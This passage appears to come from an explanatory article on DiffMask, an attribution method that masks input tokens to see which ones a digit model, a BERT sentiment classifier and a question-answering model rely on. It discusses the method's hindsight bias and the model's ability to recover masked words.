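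On the digit task, DiffMask keeps every digit when it can read only the input vectors, which don't yet show which digits matter. One layer later, it correctly keeps all the 8s and 1s and drops the others. The shared extra network seems essential to this. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted the mask to each text separately, the results resembled those of the search.

They then applied DiffMask to a BERT sentiment classifier. Its F1 score was 37.9% on whole texts and 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, so the classifier didn't need the masked tokens. DiffMask could drop punctuation, pronouns and words like "the" everywhere, and it kept adjectives and nouns longest. In a question-answering example about where a football team practised, the search kept only the answer, while DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the names of all the possible answers.

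DiffMask reduces hindsight bias more convincingly in the lower layers than in the upper ones. De Cao and colleagues criticize an earlier method for choosing its mask from later layers, where the outcome is already visible. But at layer 12 of BERT, DiffMask also uses vectors that contain most of the decision. If it drops "lifeless" there, the vectors still indicate a negative review, but the word may have helped produce them.

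It doesn't stop the model from recovering masked words either. In question answering, DiffMask dropped prepositions after the first layer on average, and De Cao and colleagues suggest this is because BERT can infer them from the rest of the text. A low score can therefore mean that a word was irrelevant to the classifier's prediction, or that the classifier could infer it from the other words.
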